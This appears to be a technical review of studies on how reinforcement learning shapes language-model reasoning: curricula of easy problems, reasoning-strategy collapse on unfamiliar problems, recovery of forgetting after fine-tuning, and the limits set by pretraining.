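The table shows how often the model correctly applied certain combined steps in circuits where they were possible. X and Y stand for any expression, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

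| Combined step | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | no | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not have memorized the strings. It also used a third combination, which training had never required. As in the first two, the part in brackets is always true or always false. The model never used the last combination, which works differently. That combination is a standard rule of logic that was probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so the model's failure to use it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only brought back rules learned in pretraining.

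### A proof that depends on easy problems

In the grammar, training on easier problems prepared the model for harder ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proved that easy problems can be essential. In its task, the model sees the links of two separate n-point chains, in no particular order. It gets a starting point on one chain and must name that chain's last point. The reward depends only on the final answer.

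The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It can move forward along the links, move backward, or switch to the other chain. Moving forward every time is the efficient solution. But a model that moves back and forth on the right chain also gets the full reward when it reaches the end, so the reward alone doesn't favour the efficient solution.

The theorem covers a transformer with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. Suppose that a fraction c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, however long the chains are, and that the rest start much further away. Then after a training time of order

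n² / (c·ε²)

every step that the model writes is a forward step with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the starting point.

The proof needs several more assumptions:

- Before training, the model moves forward somewhat more often than backward and has a clear chance of switching chains.
- Training follows the exact average gradient and changes only the attention weights, which start out treating all points alike.
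- The model can write only points on the chains and never writes the same point twice in a row.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found in experiments that learning still worked without most of these simplifications. They regard the initial chance of switching chains as necessary, because without it the model might already be close to a solution.

They also proved a converse result, that if every training problem starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with n. To see why, suppose the model has a 10% chance of switching chains at each step. It completes a two-step problem without switching 81% of the time, but a 50-step problem only 0.5% of the time. After a switch, it is about equally likely to end on either chain, so on long problems the reward carries almost no information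 about which steps were good.

The result fits the evidence from the grammar. The model already had a weak tendency to take the right step, and training turned that tendency into a procedure that had rarely appeared on long chains before.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find the value of a variable from a set of equations. When all the training problems were at difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that difficulty. When the training problems ranged from difficulty 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. It still solved 91.6% when the training mixture stopped at difficulty 10. Training only on very easy problems did not work, so the easy problems have to lead up to harder ones.

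### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. In the grammar and the chain task, hard problems consist of the same steps as easy ones, so whatever training reinforces on the easy problems also helps with the hard ones. A high-school problem may depend on a fact that the model lacks, and rewarding the final answer can hardly teach that fact unless the model happens to guess it. This may be why the elementary errors on MATH-500 fell but the high-school ones did not.

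The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to many checkpoints from that run. Applied directly to these checkpoints, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This would help explain the coverage wall, since Qin and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models.

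It can't be the whole explanation. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and the original base models still overtook the trained ones. However, Yue and colleagues used far more attempts, and a reversal at 100 attempts would not show up at 32. Bansal and colleagues also found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and other reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH more than making the model four times as large did. Like the experiments with the grammar, this suggests that what a model has practised in pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can build.

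Longer training can help, but not by itself. The models in the MATH-500 experiments stopped improving within 100 steps, whereas in the grammar the combined steps took thousands of iterations to appear. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and batch sizes differ. Still, stopping a run when the score levels off could prevent a later change of this kind. But when Yue and colleagues trained for longer, pass@256 kept falling.

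Most of the evidence for a coverage wall comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them released in 2024, and it doesn't describe the limits of current systems. By December 2026, AI systems had resolved many well-known open problems in mathematics. We can't tell from these results how much reinforcement learning contributed, because those systems also differ from the small models in pretraining, size and the number of attempts they can make.

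## Whether the learned strategy holds on unfamiliar problems

In the grammar and chain tasks, what training reinforced on easy problems also helped on harder ones. This doesn't always happen. A model may use the intended strategy on nearly all familiar problems and then stop using it when the problems change.

A strategy's share can vary from problem to problem, and a test set drawn the same way as the training set reflects only its share on familiar problems. Two models could have the same shares on all of those problems and very different shares on unfamiliar ones.

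Reading a model's solutions can show how often it uses the intended strategy, but only on the problems in the test. If all of those problems are familiar, the model could solve every one flawlessly with that strategy and still not use it on unfamiliar problems.

### Finding the input from the output

Pang and Wang (2026) produced such a model in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. Each of their problems gives an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several different inputs that produce the given output.

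One of the functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign and comparing the last digit with the first. For the output "22", the two digits of the input must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct. A model can find these by derivation, writing down the equation and solving it, or by brute-force enumeration, guessing whole strings and running each one through the function.

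Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions and tested it on six others. In training and in the familiar test, outputs had four to six digits and the model had to give two inputs. Four further tests changed the problems:

- The model had to give three to six inputs.
- Outputs had six to ten digits.
- Both of these changes applied at once.
- The functions were of a new kind, in which the input and the output differ in length.

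On familiar problems, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when it only had to give more inputs. On the other three tests, it used derivation in fewer than half of its answers, and its accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most of the failures, the model kept enumerating digits until it reached the 8,192-token limit.

The model answered each problem once, at temperature zero, so these are shares of problems, not of repeated attempts at the same problem. Pang and Wang call the change "reasoning-strategy collapse," whereas *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* uses "strategy collapse" to mean the loss of distinct strategies late in training.

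### Adding functions with a single solution

The remedy was to make half of the training problems use functions for which every output has exactly one input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. The model then had to find only that input. These problems look less like the tests, which ask for several inputs, but they greatly increased derivation. Accuracy on familiar problems stayed at 91–92%. The table shows the results on the length-changing functions for three pairs of training runs:

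| Run | Derivation, original training | Derivation, mixed training | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, mixed training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 48.0% | 91.6% | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| First repeat | 46.0% | 95.1% | 5.7% | 21.6% |
| Second repeat | 50.8% | 93.2% | 4.1% | 18.3% |

This is probably because guessing succeeds less often when there is only one solution. In the example above, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings produce "22", so a random guess is right 16% of the time, compared with 1% for a one-to-one function. The gap in success rate between derivation and enumeration is therefore wider with a one-to-one function, and policy gradients shift the shares faster when that gap is wide.

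Pang and Wang describe this in terms of the credit each token receives, which is how much writing that token changes the model's chance of eventually succeeding. A derivation step rules out many candidates at once, so it tends to raise this chance more than checking a single guess does. With large groups, GRPO gives each token this credit on average, even though it only rewards whole answers. This explains how rewarding answers can strengthen good reasoning, but a token that commits the model to a reliable cue also raises the chance of success and earns credit in the same way.

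Two other changes to training led the model to use derivation more often. One cut the token limit to about 5,000, and the other ruled out certain digits in the solutions. Neither matched the overall accuracy of the mixed training.

### What the controls rule out

The benefit of the mixed training does not seem to come from including more kinds of function, since it did not appear when Pang and Wang instead added the same number of extra functions with multiple solutions. Greater difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since the model's training reward on the mixed problems soon caught up with the reward in the original training and ended slightly higher. When they repeated the comparison with a different set of functions, the mixed training again led to more derivation and better accuracy on unfamiliar problems, although the original training did less badly than before.

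These controls support the claim that single-solution problems encourage derivation, but they don't show that more derivation accounts for all of the gain in accuracy. Averaged over the three runs, the original model used derivation on 48% of the length-changing problems and scored 5.3%, so derivation can have succeeded at most 11% of the time. Using derivation on 93% of the problems at that success rate would bring accuracy to about 10%, but the mixed model scored 21.7%. Derivation must also have become more reliable, unless the original model used it on the harder problems. It may have improved through practice, since the single-solution functions add numbers to digits and keep only the last digit, and the length-changing functions use similar arithmetic with remainders.

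Other mixtures separate the two effects more clearly. When three quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than the model trained on an equal mixture. Pang and Wang examined 128 unfamiliar problems on which models trained with different mixtures disagreed. The model trained on mostly single-solution problems made execution errors on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It also gave too few solutions on 11.7%, probably because it had less practice giving several.

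### How the judge classified the solutions

Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model, was instructed to label each solution as derivation if equations produced most of the digits, and as enumeration if the model that wrote the solution had guessed most of them independently. Its labels matched manual ones for 96 of 100 solutions. It labelled wrong answers as well as right ones, so the share of each label is not biased towards successful solutions.

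Pang and Wang also used a third label, for solutions that were mostly repetition, and counted these as enumeration. According to the judge's instructions, such a solution may have started with valid derivation. Some of the apparent switch to enumeration could therefore be derivation that got stuck, which is a failure of execution. Agreement with manual labels doesn't rule this out if the people labelling followed the same rule. Reporting the repetitive solutions separately, sorted by how they began, would show how many were derivations that got stuck.

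The models' internal states provide some evidence that the mixed model really chooses a strategy. A linear classifier could partly predict the original model's strategy before that model had written any reasoning, but it could predict the mixed model's strategy only after that model had analysed the function. This suggests that the original model often settled on a strategy too early. The comparison controlled for each problem's function and test, but problems within a test could still differ in length and in the number of solutions requested, so the classifier may have been detecting difficulty rather than strategy.

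### Neither a shortcut nor a weak starting model

Enumeration is a valid method that works on any function given enough time, and a guess that passes a correct check is a correct solution. It fails here because the number of candidates grows tenfold with each extra digit. Enumeration is not a shortcut in the strict sense because it uses no irrelevant cue, so swapping a cue, the most direct test for a shortcut, would not have detected it.

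The starting model was also strong enough to learn derivation. It learned to solve familiar problems that way, and after the mixed training it used derivation on more than 90% of the length-changing problems too. Pang and Wang chose it partly for this reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on familiar problems after reinforcement learning, so its failures on harder ones would have been weak evidence about its choice of strategy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps, which left little to observe. However, the main result comes from one starting model, selected because it was likely to show the effect.

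It is uncertain whether the benefit extends to ordinary mathematics. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the model with mixed training scored 39.8% and the one with the original training 35.9%. But most of this gap comes from three small competition sets, where the difference is seven problems out of 100.

### When reinforcement learning restores a lost ability

Pang and Wang applied reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-tuned model. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first, training the model to imitate worked solutions. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied how each stage affects performance on out-of-distribution problems, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

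The main task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

During supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). It then fell through checkpoint 1,100, while accuracy under the original rule kept improving. A developer who monitored only familiar problems would have seen no reason to stop. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but it generally did not exceed the earlier peak.

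The same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO gives a clear picture of these limits. The table averages the accuracy under the changed rule over groups of starting checkpoints:

| Starting checkpoints | Before RL | After RL | Checkpoints where RL helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–300 | 18.2% | 15.7% | 0 of 3 |
| 400–1,100 | 14.6% | 17.5% | 8 of 8 |
| 1,200–1,600 | 15.1% | 9.6% | 0 of 5 |

Each score comes from 234 problems and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small change in any one score could be noise. The consistent pattern across neighbouring checkpoints is better evidence. The best score after reinforcement learning, 19.7%, only equalled the best score before it.

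Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the rewards, from which the model learns little when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. They also suggest that reinforcement learning can help because many hands of cards have several correct formulas. A checker rewards all of them, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes the model less likely to write any formula except the one in the data.

Qwen2.5-7B's average out-of-distribution score on public benchmarks was 55.3 before any fine-tuning, fell to 51.1 during supervised fine-tuning, and recovered to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. In this case, the drop was from the model's original level, not from a peak reached early in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning restored most of the lost average, but results differed widely between abilities. After both stages, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was above its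 original level (71.4 against 67.1), while the score for following instructions was still far below it (52.3 against 61.4).

Reinforcement learning can also cause such losses. When Jin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the same model with GRPO for 400 steps, its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5, while its competition mathematics scores rose slightly.

### Gains that depend on pretraining

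Nobody outside the developer knows exactly which problems were familiar to a public model from pretraining. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, avoided this uncertainty by training transformers with 45 million parameters from scratch. The models had to transform short strings by replacing each character according to a fixed table, moving the first character to the end, or combining these operations in sequence.

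The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar kind of problem, then fine-tuned the model on familiar problems and applied GRPO. They did this for four kinds of change:

| Unfamiliar problems | After GRPO, with none in pretraining | Gains from GRPO, with some in pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| three steps instead of one or two | 0% | 8 to 39 points |
| seven characters instead of five or six | 0% | up to 21 points |
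| a different set of characters | 0% | up to 30 points |
| both operations in one problem | 0% | up to 10 points |

The gains were small for combined operations partly because the model already solved 75% of these problems before GRPO, even with just 2.5% of such problems in the pretraining data.

The one exception to these zero results was a model pretrained only on two- and three-step problems. It initially solved no one-step problems, but training on them with GRPO raised its accuracy by about 6 points. Every longer solution includes single steps, so the model could already perform the necessary operation and had to learn to stop sooner.

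Ni and colleagues also prove that GRPO only reweights what the starting model can produce, so correct answers with a probability of zero stay at zero. This theorem doesn't explain the zeros in the results, because a language model gives every answer a probability above zero. With β at 0.005, as in most of these experiments, the best balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 10⁸⁷, so even a correct answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ would become almost certain. A better explanation is that the model never produced a correct answer during training, which lasted only 60 steps and included at most about 31,000 attempts.

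The short training also limits what the zeros show, because the new combinations in the grammar experiment took thousands of iterations to become common. Ni and colleagues' results show that 60 training steps can't supply a missing procedure and that a little exposure in pretraining makes a large difference.

Both 2025 studies suggest that the starting model strongly limits how well reinforcement learning generalizes. But Pang and Wang's two models had the same starting point and differed only in the problems they were trained on, so the choice of training problems can determine whether a model uses an available strategy outside the training distribution.

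### What a convincing test contains

A convincing test on Qin and colleagues' synthetic task would include harder problems, such as chains of 20 actions instead of five to ten, and contexts that point to wrong actions. Small error rates compound over longer chains, so a lower score on them would not by itself mean that the model had changed its strategy. Researchers would need to check whether the model's wrong actions were the ones the contexts suggested.

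A problem can be unfamiliar without being harder. For example, the contexts could appear in a different place in the prompt, or the problem could use context tokens the model has never seen. A model that has learned to ignore contexts only in their usual position might still be affected by them elsewhere.

Researchers should record the strategies behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) groups correct answers by strategy and counts the loss of a strategy as harmful only if coverage or performance on out-of-distribution problems also falls. Losing a strategy isn't always harmful, since a model that stops using a shortcut has lost one too. Researchers should also run the same tests on the pretrained model and several later checkpoints, because comparing only with the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning can make a recovered ability look new.
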